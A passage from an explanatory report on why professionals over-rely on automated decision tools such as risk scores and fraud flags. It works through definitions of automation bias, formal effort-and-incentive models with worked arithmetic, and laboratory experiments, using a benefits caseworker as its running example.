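# Why professionals over-rely on automated decision tools, and the harm to the people they decide about

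## What over-reliance on a decision tool is, and how it is measured

Many professionals now make decisions about other people using a decision tool, which is software that gives them a score, flag, summary or recommendation about a case while they make the final decision. For example, a judge sets bail after seeing a risk score, and an insurance reviewer opens a claim that arrives with a suggested denial. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, such as a patient, claimant or defendant. Researchers have studied how well people use such tools for about thirty years, first in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals, courts and welfare offices.

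A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, has ten minutes to review a housing support claim with a fraud flag beside it. She can accept the flag, which stops the payment, or she can open the file, read the bank statements and letters, and decide for herself. The flag is usually right. If it is wrong and she accepts it, the claimant misses the rent, and she may never hear about the mistake.

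Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown the error. For example, software might flag a claim because it has treated a one-off insurance payout as undeclared income. If a letter in the file explains the payout and the caseworker accepts the flag anyway, she over-relies on the tool. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. The caseworker would under-rely on the tool if she ignored a correct flag and approved a fraudulent claim because most of last month's flags were wrong.

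Laboratory researchers often use a shorter definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. That is too broad for an office, because it includes a caseworker who accepts a wrong flag when nothing in the file contradicts it. She has made a mistake, but checking the file would not have revealed it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make the same distinction for pilots. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the visible instruments contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available.

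It is harder to settle how much checking is reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues think that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. Their example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of targets, which analysts reportedly sometimes approved within seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system and not from a bias in the analysts. This is a fair point about blame, but it works badly as a rule for counting errors, because an office could stop its errors from counting as over-reliance by cutting the ten minutes to two. It seems better to base the standard of checking on what the affected person stands to lose, and to treat the ten minutes as a possible cause of over-reliance.

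### Where the ideas came from

In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often happen because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the machine. A ten-minute quota might count as abuse, which they thought could promote both misuse and disuse.

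*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit of automation.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The concept developed in research on airline pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) applied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker stops a payment because of a false flag.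 An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when she passes an unflagged claim containing an obvious forgery. Pilots made commission errors in an early simulator study by Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

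Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target on a screen while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right. They also underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Excessive faith in the aid therefore does not seem to fully explain these students' errors.

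The students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, so a tool can cause new errors and still reduce the total number.

The students who followed a directive that the gauges contradicted may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call not looking "weak" automation bias and treat it as something close to negligence. They call following the tool while aware of the contrary evidence "strong" automation bias, a form of deference. Skitka tried to separate the two by giving other students written scenarios (a plane, a car, a nuclear plant) in which the computer and the gauges disagreed and both readings were equally plain. These students showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the first group hadn't looked at the gauges,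 though answering a question about a written scenario is quite different from monitoring a real system.

Researchers disagree on how far complacency, a related idea, overlaps with automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that some treat them as distinct and others as expressions of the same mechanisms of attention and decision. The paper uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity, but the distinction is still useful. Complacency is reduced monitoring, as when the caseworker stops opening any of the claims that arrive without a flag. Automation bias concerns how she reaches a decision, and it can occur even with the file open, if she reads the letter about the payout and lets the flag outweigh it.

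A caseworker who wrongly stops someone's housing support does not lose her own. She therefore lacks whatever restraint pilots get from sharing the danger of their mistakes, such as shutting down the wrong engine.

### From alarms to scores to summaries

Decision tools have changed since the cockpit studies. An alarm concerns one event, and the operator can often check it against another instrument. A risk score usually predicts something, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, and there is no second instrument to check it against. To check the score, a professional has to go back to the case and form a judgement from the beginning.

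Some newer decision tools use language models to summarise a file or draft a decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why older measures of over-reliance suit these tools badly. Those measures assume that a tool gives one recommendation, which is right or wrong, and that a person accepts or rejects it at one moment. But a generated text can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a user can adopt its framing while rejecting its conclusion. If the caseworker's tool produced only a one-page summary of the file, and the summary left out the letter about the payout, she would have no recommendation to accept or reject. She might reason carefully from the summary and still wrongly stop the payment, and a record of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show the error. Ibrahim and colleagues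 propose observing how people check the output, such as whether they open the underlying sources, and running controlled studies with planted errors.

### Why a high agreement rate does not prove over-reliance

The easiest measure for an office to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Human review is a person's examination of a tool's output before or after it takes effect, and rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them. A very high agreement rate does not prove that human review has become rubber-stamping, as a small calculation shows.

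Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in 50 of them. A reviewer overrides 20, so the agreement rate is 98%. If all 20 overrides correct real errors, 30 wrong decisions remain. If none do, the reviewer adds 20 errors to the original 50, for a total of 70. Each right override removes one error and each wrong override adds one, so the reviewer improves on the tool alone only if more than half of the overrides are right.

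| What the reviewer does | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions | Share of wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| Overrides 20, all real errors | 98% | 30 | 60% |
| Overrides 20, none a real error | 98% | 70 | 100% |
| Overrides 50, all real errors | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Overrides 200 at random (expected result) | 80% | 230 | 80% |

A perfect reviewer would still agree with this tool 95% of the time. The reviewer who agrees with it least often looks the most independent but does by far the most damage. Low override rates for real tools are therefore not enough on their own to show over-reliance.

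The last column gives that second fact, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepted. Computing it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know this because they chose the cases, but office staff mostly do not. A wrongly stopped payment may come to light if the claimant appeals, and many claimants will not. The 60% is also an upper limit on over-reliance as defined above. If the file gave no hint of the error in 12 of the 30 wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepted, a check could have caught only 38 of the errors. Over-reliance then accounts for 18 of those 38 (47%).

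Over-reliance also depends on what the person would have decided alone. If the caseworker would have stopped the payment on her own reading of the file, the false flag did not change her decision. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI system that does worse than the user would, and under-reliance as failing to use one that does better, as when a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures based on the same comparison in 2023, and ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used them. Participants decide, see the advice, and decide again. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance is how often they switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice. Neither measure counts cases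 in which the person and the tool made the same mistake independently.

These measures are better, but they require the researcher to record a person's decision before showing the advice. Deciding first is itself a known safeguard against over-reliance, a form of cognitive forcing (a design that makes people think before accepting advice). Twenty of the 22 experiments used some version of this sequence. The caseworker gets the flag and the claim together, so the laboratory figures may understate how much she over-relies on the flag. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise, so it is unclear whether a trained professional would do better or worse.

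Asking people how much they trust a tool cannot replace measuring how much they rely on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

People worry that professionals over-rely on decision tools, that saving effort is a main reason, and that ordinary people are worse off as a result. Each of these claims could be true even if the next were false.

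To show that over-reliance happens, researchers need cases in which the tool was wrong and the user could have detected the error. They can create such cases by planting errors in experiments, and experiments with working professionals are stronger evidence than those with students. They can also find such cases in records of tools in use, but only if someone later established the right answer. Otherwise, they can measure only how often users agreed with the tool.

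Effort here means the time and mental work that a professional spends on deciding or checking a case independently. Mistakes by busy people are not enough to show that avoiding this effort causes over-reliance, because overtrust, fear of blame and lack of skill would produce many of the same errors. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that make checking easier or harder and change nothing else, and from workplace trials of safeguards that do something similar. A formal model can show that a professional may be better off skipping the check, but not that anyone skips it for that reason. Interviews record the reasons people give, but a caseworker may not know her real reasons or may prefer not to admit them.

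To show that over-reliance harmed someone, one must establish four things about the case: the output was wrong, the professional accepted it, a reasonable check would have caught the error, and a loss followed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asserts that automation bias has already harmed innocent bystanders, with results ranging from false legal accusations to death. One can test each of these points using case reports and court findings. These sources cannot show how often such harm occurs, because they leave out the cases in which a caseworker checked a wrong flag and corrected it. Legal rules on human review establish what checking an institution owes the affected person, but only evidence from practice can show whether the checking takes place.

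To tell whether people are worse off overall, we also need to compare decisions made with the tool to the same decisions made without it. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid followed most of its wrong directives but still got five more responses per hundred right than students without one.

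## Formal models: when skipping the check pays the professional

A professional can know exactly how accurate a decision tool is, reason correctly about it, and still do best for herself by accepting advice that is worse than her own judgement. Several formal models show when this happens. In these models, checking the advice takes time and thought but lowers the chance of a mistake that would have consequences for her. The affected person usually bears most of the harm from a mistake, so the professional may check less than that person would want.

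### The effort rule

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a simple version. A person sees a tool's recommendation and either accepts it or works out the case alone. Five quantities determine which choice is better for her:

- P_AI is the probability that the tool is right about this case.
- P_H is the probability that she would be right if she worked it out alone.
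- γ (gamma) is what she gains from a correct final decision.
- β (beta) is what she loses from a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the effort cost of working out the case.

If she accepts the recommendation, she gains γ with probability P_AI and loses β otherwise. Her expected payoff is P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI × (γ + β) − β. If she decides alone, the same steps give P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. Comparing the two, she does at least as well by accepting whenever

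P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is her personal stake, or how much better a right decision is for her than a wrong one. If she didn't mind effort, she would accept only advice at least as good as her own judgement. When she does mind it, she also accepts advice that is worse by up to λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a caseworker decides 90% of claims correctly on her own and her tool decides 85% correctly. Deciding a claim herself takes 1 unit of effort, and her stake in getting it right is 10 units. The threshold is 0.90 − 1/10 = 0.80, and the tool's accuracy is above it, so she accepts the tool's advice. The extra accuracy from deciding alone would be worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to her on each claim, less than the effort of 1. Over 1,000 claims, accepting the advice produces 150 wrong decisions instead of 100.

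This calculation leaves out the claimant's loss. Holstein and colleagues do not model a third party, but the following illustration adds one. If the claimant also loses 90 from a wrong decision, the total stake is 100 and the threshold rises to 0.89. The caseworker should now decide alone, because an effort of 1 prevents an expected loss of 5. Counting the claimant's loss therefore rules out tools with an accuracy between 0.80 and 0.89 that would be good enough for her alone. Some effort-saving is still reasonable above 0.89, where even someone who counted the claimant's loss in full would accept a tool slightly worse than herself, since her time has other uses.

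Holstein and colleagues count it as over-reliance whenever someone accepts advice that is worse than their own judgement. This report has so far used a narrower definition, under which the caseworker over-relies only in those of the 150 cases where a reasonable check would have exposed the error. Holstein and colleagues present the effort term as one driver of over-reliance, alongside cognitive ones such as misplaced trust. To offset the effort term, they propose a bonus for correct independent decisions, which they tested in an experiment.

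### Why better tools weaken checking

The effort rule compares accepting a recommendation with starting from scratch, but a caseworker can also check the recommendation against the file. Suppose such a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of the tool's errors. If the tool is wrong about 5% of claims, each check has a 4% chance of catching an error, so she catches one error per 25 checks. If the tool is wrong about 1% of claims, she catches one per 125 checks, which takes nearly 21 hours. Losing a payment by mistake harms a claimant just as much at the lower error rate, but each correction takes five times as much of the caseworker's time.

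Now suppose she would spend up to 300 minutes to avoid one wrong decision, and that her checks never overturn a correct output.

| Tool's error rate | Minutes of checking per error caught | Does she check? | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | Yes | 10 |
| 4% | 313 | No | 40 |
| 2% | 625 | No | 20 |
| 1% | 1,250 | No | 10 |

When the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, wrong decisions quadruple from 1% to 4%, because she stops checking, and her checks had caught four in five of the tool's errors. The tool's rate has to fall to 1% before claimants face as few wrong decisions as before. The figure of 300 minutes is invented, but a different figure would only change the error rate at which she stops checking.

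An office might try to pay for accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who can submit a tool's output with no effort, or put in effort to improve the chance of catching an error. If pay depends only on the accuracy that the employer observes, the cost of keeping the worker checking grows without limit as the tool approaches perfection, because checking adds less and less accuracy. The caseworker's checks raise accuracy by 4 percentage points when the tool errs 5% of the time and by 0.8 points when it errs 1% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy must be five times larger to get her to spend the same ten minutes checking. Bastani and Cachon formalised a related paradox for certain payment schemes in 2025.

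*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation's designer, who can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI system. The AI system's choices may fit her goals better, but she may also need the employee to work at learning which option is best, and an employee without the final say has less reason to do so. When she wants that effort, she is more likely in the model to leave the decision with the employee, to invest less in the AI system's reliability, and to adopt a system that may be biased. A plain-language account of the model from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the risk of reduced effort as people falling asleep at the wheel.

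An employee who formally keeps the final say can lose the incentive to check in the same way. If reading the file almost never changes the outcome, the caseworker has little reason to read it. An office choosing between the 5% tool and the 4% tool in the table would make fewer mistakes with the 5% tool, unless it had another way to make her check. But a tool with a 0.5% error rate would lead to fewer mistakes than either, even with no checking, so a weaker tool is better only within a certain range of error rates.

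Skipping checks may also make later checks harder. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. In that model, people lose skill when they leave cases to the tool and regain it by dealing with the tool's failures. A more reliable tool fails less often, so people must work a larger share of cases themselves to stay equally skilled, and that share approaches 100% as failures disappear. For radiologists, the paper puts that share above 90%. The paradox weakens if people also learn from checking correct outputs, but it disappears only if they learn as much from those as from failures. For the caseworker, lost skill would mean a lower P_H and probably a higher λ, both of which make accepting more attractive.

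### Delegating with and without a check

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to a tool and check the result, or give it to the tool without checking. A detection function, φ(s), gives the probability that checking effort s exposes an error in the tool's output. With no effort she finds nothing, and each further unit of effort raises the probability by less than the one before. One form they use is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's checking ability. When she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand.

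A delegated task therefore succeeds if the tool gets it right, or if the tool gets it wrong, the worker notices, and she then gets it right herself. If p_a is the tool's success rate and p_w is the worker's, the probability of success is

p = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The worker and the institution value the outcome differently:

- Worker's utility: b_W × p − ℓ_W × (1 − p) − cost
- Institution's utility: b_I × p − ℓ_I × (1 − p) − ξ × cost

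Here b is the benefit from success and ℓ is the loss from failure, with subscripts W for the worker and I for the institution. The cost is the worker's effort in doing, checking and redoing tasks, and ξ (xi) is the weight the institution gives to that effort. The worker chooses what is best for her, and the institution has to accept the result.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the tool at 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker (b_W + ℓ_W) and 26 to the institution, which gives the worker's effort a weight of ξ = 0.3. A worker who is too poor at checking the tool's output for checking to be worth the effort will either delegate everything or do everything by hand. Delegating loses her 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 per task because the tool is less accurate. If a task takes her 1.5 in effort by hand, she gains 0.1 by delegating it unchecked.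 The institution loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 from the lower accuracy and recovers 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 from her saved effort, so it is 2.15 worse off. A colleague who is equally poor at checking but needs only 1.3 in effort per task does everything by hand, because delegating would save her less effort than the 1.4 she would lose in accuracy.

These two workers are nearly identical but behave in opposite ways. The worker's utility is linear in the share of work she delegates, so she delegates everything if the gain from delegating is positive and nothing if it is negative.

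A small difference in checking ability can also switch a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task to the tool. By the paper's formulas, the switch comes at a checking ability of about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a worker whose by-hand cost is 1.25. Just below that point she gets 75% of tasks right. Just above it she checks lightly, catches about 22% of the tool's errors and gets about 71% right, so the institution gets worse results from a slightly better checker. A worker at the top of the scale catches about 61% of the errors and gets about 81% right, so the tool improves her results.

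This flip leads to weak checking. In the basic model, a worker who already delegates checks less and less as her ability falls, until she stops checking. Huang and colleagues get a sudden drop to zero when they assume that the first bit of effort reveals very little, or that even a small check takes a relatively large effort. A caseworker's check may well be like that, since she has to open the file and find the bank statements before she can notice anything wrong. A small loss of skill could therefore move her from a thorough check to none.

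A better tool can also lead a worker to delegate without checking. Suppose the tool's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A poor checker who delegates now loses only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 from lower accuracy. This is less than the by-hand cost of 1.3 for one colleague, so she stops working by hand and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find such losses among workers who are efficient by hand and poor at checking. They also find that when the institution can observe checking, paying workers directly for it reduces the range of workers whose output gets worse.

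Neither utility function includes the affected person. Huang and colleagues assume that the institution has more at stake than the worker, which is plausible for a hospital that faces lawsuits but less so for a benefits agency that saves money whenever a payment stops. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a whole economy in which the cost of automating work keeps falling while human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify it. Deploying unverified systems then becomes "privately rational", with firms keeping the gains and other people bearing much of the risk. The paper is about autonomous AI agents, not caseworkers, but the same logic could apply to an agency, which may not want the check any more than its staff do.

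### Caseload limits and unequal blame

A heavy caseload raises λ, since time spent on one file is taken from the next. Holstein and colleagues single out medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads keep λ high and rewards may not reflect the value of independent judgement. If λ rises from 1 to 3 in the caseworker's example, her threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and she accepts a tool that is wrong on two claims in five.

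A fixed time limit has a different effect from a high cost. When Huang and colleagues cap the time or attention available to a worker, some workers can no longer do the task by hand, and those who are poor at checking switch to delegating it without checking. Suppose an office assigns a caseworker 96 claims for an eight-hour day. She can make at most 48 ten-minute checks, even if she does nothing else. A heavier penalty for errors might change which claims she checks, but it can't increase the number she has time to check.

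Blame is another possible influence. The models of Holstein and Huang each apply the same penalty to a wrong decision whether the worker followed the tool or overrode it. An office may treat these two mistakes very differently. A caseworker who follows a wrong flag can blame the system, but she has no such excuse if she overrides a correct flag and pays a fraudulent claim.

A small extension, offered as an illustration, shows how much this could matter. Let F be her penalty for wrongly following the flag and O her penalty for wrongly overriding it, and leave rewards aside. After reading the file, she thinks the flag is wrong with probability q. Following it costs her q × F on average, and overriding it costs (1 − q) × O. She does better by overriding only when

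q > O/(O + F)

If the penalties are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the flag is more likely wrong than right. If O is four times F, she overrides only when she is more than 80% sure the flag is wrong. She would then stop a payment even if she were 75% sure the claimant was entitled to it. Making the file quicker to read would not change this, because she has already read it. And if files rarely contain enough evidence to make her that sure, she has little reason to open them.

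If F is four times O instead, she overrides any flag she thinks has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, even though most of those flags could be right. Unequal penalties can therefore produce under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

### Rival explanations

People may fail to check for reasons that have little to do with such a calculation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both through attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. On this account, the caseworker may not have given the flagged claim her full attention because she was answering the phone and updating another file, without ever deciding that the check wasn't worth ten minutes.

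The attention account also has a formal model. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates an operator with a connectionist network, a set of simple linked units. The simulation reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of task complexity, fluctuations in the automation's reliability, and occasionally handing control back to the operator. The last effect is useful for comparing theories. Suppose an office hides the flag on every tenth claim, so caseworkers must decide those claims alone. Under the effort rule, they should treat the other nine as before, unless the practice makes them quicker or more skilled, but if the attention account is right, they may monitor those nine better.

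A simpler explanation is that people skip the check because they think the tool is better than it is. Parasuraman and Riley listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on the use of automation, but warned that these influences interact and that large individual differences make use hard to predict. Mistaken trust also fits the economic models. When Huang and colleagues let workers in their model believe that the tool with a 65% success rate succeeds 70% of the time, more workers delegate when they should not. Workers who underrate the tool do more by hand and miss some of its benefits.

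The last rival explanation is deference to authority. The caseworker reads the letter that explains the insurance payout, sees that it contradicts the flag, and stops the payment anyway because she thinks the system is entitled to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias. Unequal penalties can produce the same behaviour, but if they are the cause, she should defer less once she knows that nobody will blame her for an override, whereas if she defers out of respect for the system, she would continue to do so.

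Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

| Why she accepts a wrong output | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs her more than it brings her | Easier checks, or a larger personal stake | Presenting the same tool as less official |
| She has no time to check | Fewer cases | Heavier penalties for errors |
| Wrong overrides bring more blame | Equal blame for both mistakes | Easier checks, if she already doubts the output |
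| Other tasks take her attention | Fewer competing tasks | Accurate figures on the tool's error rate |
| She overrates the tool | Accurate figures on the tool's error rate | Easier checks, if she thinks there is nothing to find |
| She defers to its authority | Presenting the same tool as less official | Easier checks, if she has already seen the evidence |

Some observations fit several of these explanations, so they are not evidence for one over another. If people check less as a tool improves, they may be saving effort, attending less closely or trusting the tool more. A heavy workload makes checking more of an effort and also divides attention.

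Cases with high personal stakes are more informative. The crew of the Royal Majesty were aboard the ship they let drift off course, so they had a lot to lose from a navigation error. They probably did not decide that saving the effort of a position check was worth the risk of running aground. They may have mistakenly trusted the equipment, thinking a fault so unlikely that a check was pointless, or they may not have been paying attention. Mistaken trust fits Skitka's students less well, since they underrated their aid.

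### What the models assume without testing

Holstein and colleagues assume that people maximise expected utility and that rewards, penalties and effort can be added together. They also assume that the tool's stated confidence matches its real accuracy and that the person knows how likely she is to be right without the tool. They acknowledge that biases and attitudes to risk may lead people to depart from the rule, and that effort and individual accuracy are hard to observe. A caseworker who rarely learns how her decisions turned out may have no good estimate of her own accuracy.

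Huang and colleagues study one worker and one task, treat checking ability as fixed, and leave out learning and the loss of skill. They apply the model to records from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. With the tool, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The tool alone managed 36.8%. These results look like the trade of accuracy for effort that the model describes, but they cannot show whether the clinician checked the optimal amount, because Huang and colleagues assumed this to estimate the clinician's stake. They describe the exercise as a way of mapping data to the model, not as validation.

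These models also leave out the harm that checking can do, which is a more serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether affected people lose out. In the model of Huang and colleagues, and in that of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a worker who checks may catch an error but never overturns a correct output, whereas real reviewers sometimes do. Suppose a caseworker's check catches 80% of the tool's errors but also leads her to reject 5% of its correct outputs. If the tool errs on 5% of claims, 1,000 checks correct 40 wrong decisions and overturn about 48 correct ones. If it errs on 1%, they correct 8 and overturn about 50. In both cases, claimants would get fewer wrong decisions overall if she skipped the checks, even if she did so only to save time.

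The models also don't specify what the payoffs include. Holstein and colleagues note that money does not capture professional commitment, career prospects or relations with colleagues, all of which could change how much a mistake matters to someone. If the caseworker skips the check, one can say that it took a lot of effort. If she does it for a stranger's benefit and no reward, one can say that her conscience raised β. Because both quantities can vary freely, the effort rule fits either choice. An experimenter can test the rule only by changing the effort of checking and seeing whether people's behaviour changes with it.

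## Laboratory experiments that change the effort of checking

Under the effort rule, the caseworker would rather avoid the effort of thinking each time she opens a file. Psychologists and economists had long assumed that people avoid mental effort, and Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In the first of their six experiments, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour matched the previous card 90% of the time, so they could usually carry on with the same task. In the other deck the colour matched only 10% of the time. Nobody told them about the difference, but they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials.

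The participants had no reason to hurry, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever their pace. Fourteen made mistakes at a higher rate with the easier deck but still chose it on 80% of trials, so avoiding mistakes does not explain their choice. Twelve said they noticed no difference between the decks, yet they chose the easier one on 71% of trials. People can therefore avoid mental effort without knowing it, so a caseworker who sincerely believes she checks every flag may be wrong.

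Choosing the easier deck did no harm, however, whereas a caseworker who skips the file makes more wrong decisions. Only experiments that include wrong advice can show whether people still save effort when doing so leads to more errors.

### Making the check easier

Designers often add an explanation to a tool's recommendation so that people can spot the bad ones. Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that this was partly because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and the AI system's explanation took about as much effort to read as the passage. In another, people guessed the calories in food from a photo, and the explanation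 listed ingredients whose calories they would also have had to guess.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The first study varied the difficulty of the maze. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong suggestions as often as people who saw only the suggestion. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more work than checking the explanation, people with an explanation over-relied less than those without one. The next two studies varied the difficulty of the explanation, and over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow.

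The fourth study, with 114 participants, varied the reward for a correct answer, and over-reliance fell as the reward rose. The fifth measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to understand.

These results fit the effort rule well, since people over-relied less when checking took less effort and when they had more at stake. They do not rule out the attention account, because an explanation that is easy to follow also makes a mistake more visible, and someone might notice it without deciding to make an effort. The reward study avoids this problem, because paying people more does not make a mistake easier to see. It also suggests that people could have caught some of the errors they accepted at lower pay. But higher pay may make people more attentive as well as making effort more worthwhile,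 and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not study trust.

The form of the explanation would matter more to the caseworker than whether she gets one. Three paragraphs on why a claim looks suspicious could take as long to assess as the file itself. If the tool instead linked to the one payment it counted as income and showed the insurer's letter beside it, checking would take seconds.

### Making the override harder

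An office might let a caseworker accept a flag with one click but require her to write something whenever she rejects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a design of this kind on 2,784 people paid to do short tasks online. For each table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, participants had to say whether a figure "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had chosen these figures themselves. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type the right one.

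Participants who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and these two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

Beck and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they write that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". They leave out the fall in false corrections and the unchanged accuracy, and in the results they describe only a "weak tendency" to avoid work by reporting fewer errors. The experiment supports the claim that people override less when overriding takes more effort, but it does not show that their decisions got worse overall.

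Participants may have made fewer false corrections because they had to find the right figure before they could type it. Those who suspected an error but could not find a better figure in the table had a reason to reconsider. If this explanation is right, the requirement prevented some bad overrides but also discouraged some good ones.

Making flags harder to reject can harm claimants even if overall accuracy stays the same. If caseworkers had to write a reason for every flag they rejected, they might accept more false flags and reject fewer correct ones. The total number of mistakes might not change, but more honest claimants would lose their payments and fewer fraudulent claims would be paid.

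Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, which seems to conflict with the maze study. They suggest that it may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. The pattern of mistakes supports the last explanation. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules, and more money is unlikely to help someone who has read the table but misunderstood it.

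Attitudes to AI predicted performance best. Some participants had completed a survey on AI and automation about a week before the task. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Because attitudes cannot be randomly assigned, something else about these people might explain the difference. Also, fewer than half of the participants took the survey.

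The sceptics' advantage also depended on how often the suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues scored seven of the ten tables, and four of those seven had a wrong figure. Sceptics rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, which helps when most suggestions are wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than a colleague but also rejects 5 points more of the right ones. Her accuracy is about 3.6 points higher than the colleague's when four in seven suggestions are wrong, but about 4.3 points lower when the tool is wrong on only 5% of claims.

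### A chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In the maze and emissions experiments, participants saw the AI system's suggestion whether they wanted it or not. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint, reports three experiments in which people could choose whether to consult an AI system. The 1,372 participants answered seven questions from a reasoning test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The best-known question of this kind asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

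In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built into the page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

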